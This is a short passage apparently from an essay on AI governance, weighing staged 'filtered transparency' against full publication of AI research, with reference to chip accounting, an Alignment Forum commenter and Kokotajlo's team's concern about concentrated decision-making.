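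Because publication can't be undone, the parties could start with filtered transparency and open more research as they became confident that few chips were missing. This would preserve the choice that one commenter on the Alignment Forum feared losing. But it would leave the hardest early decisions about regulation to a small group of officials and company experts, which is what Kokotajlo's team most wants to avoid.
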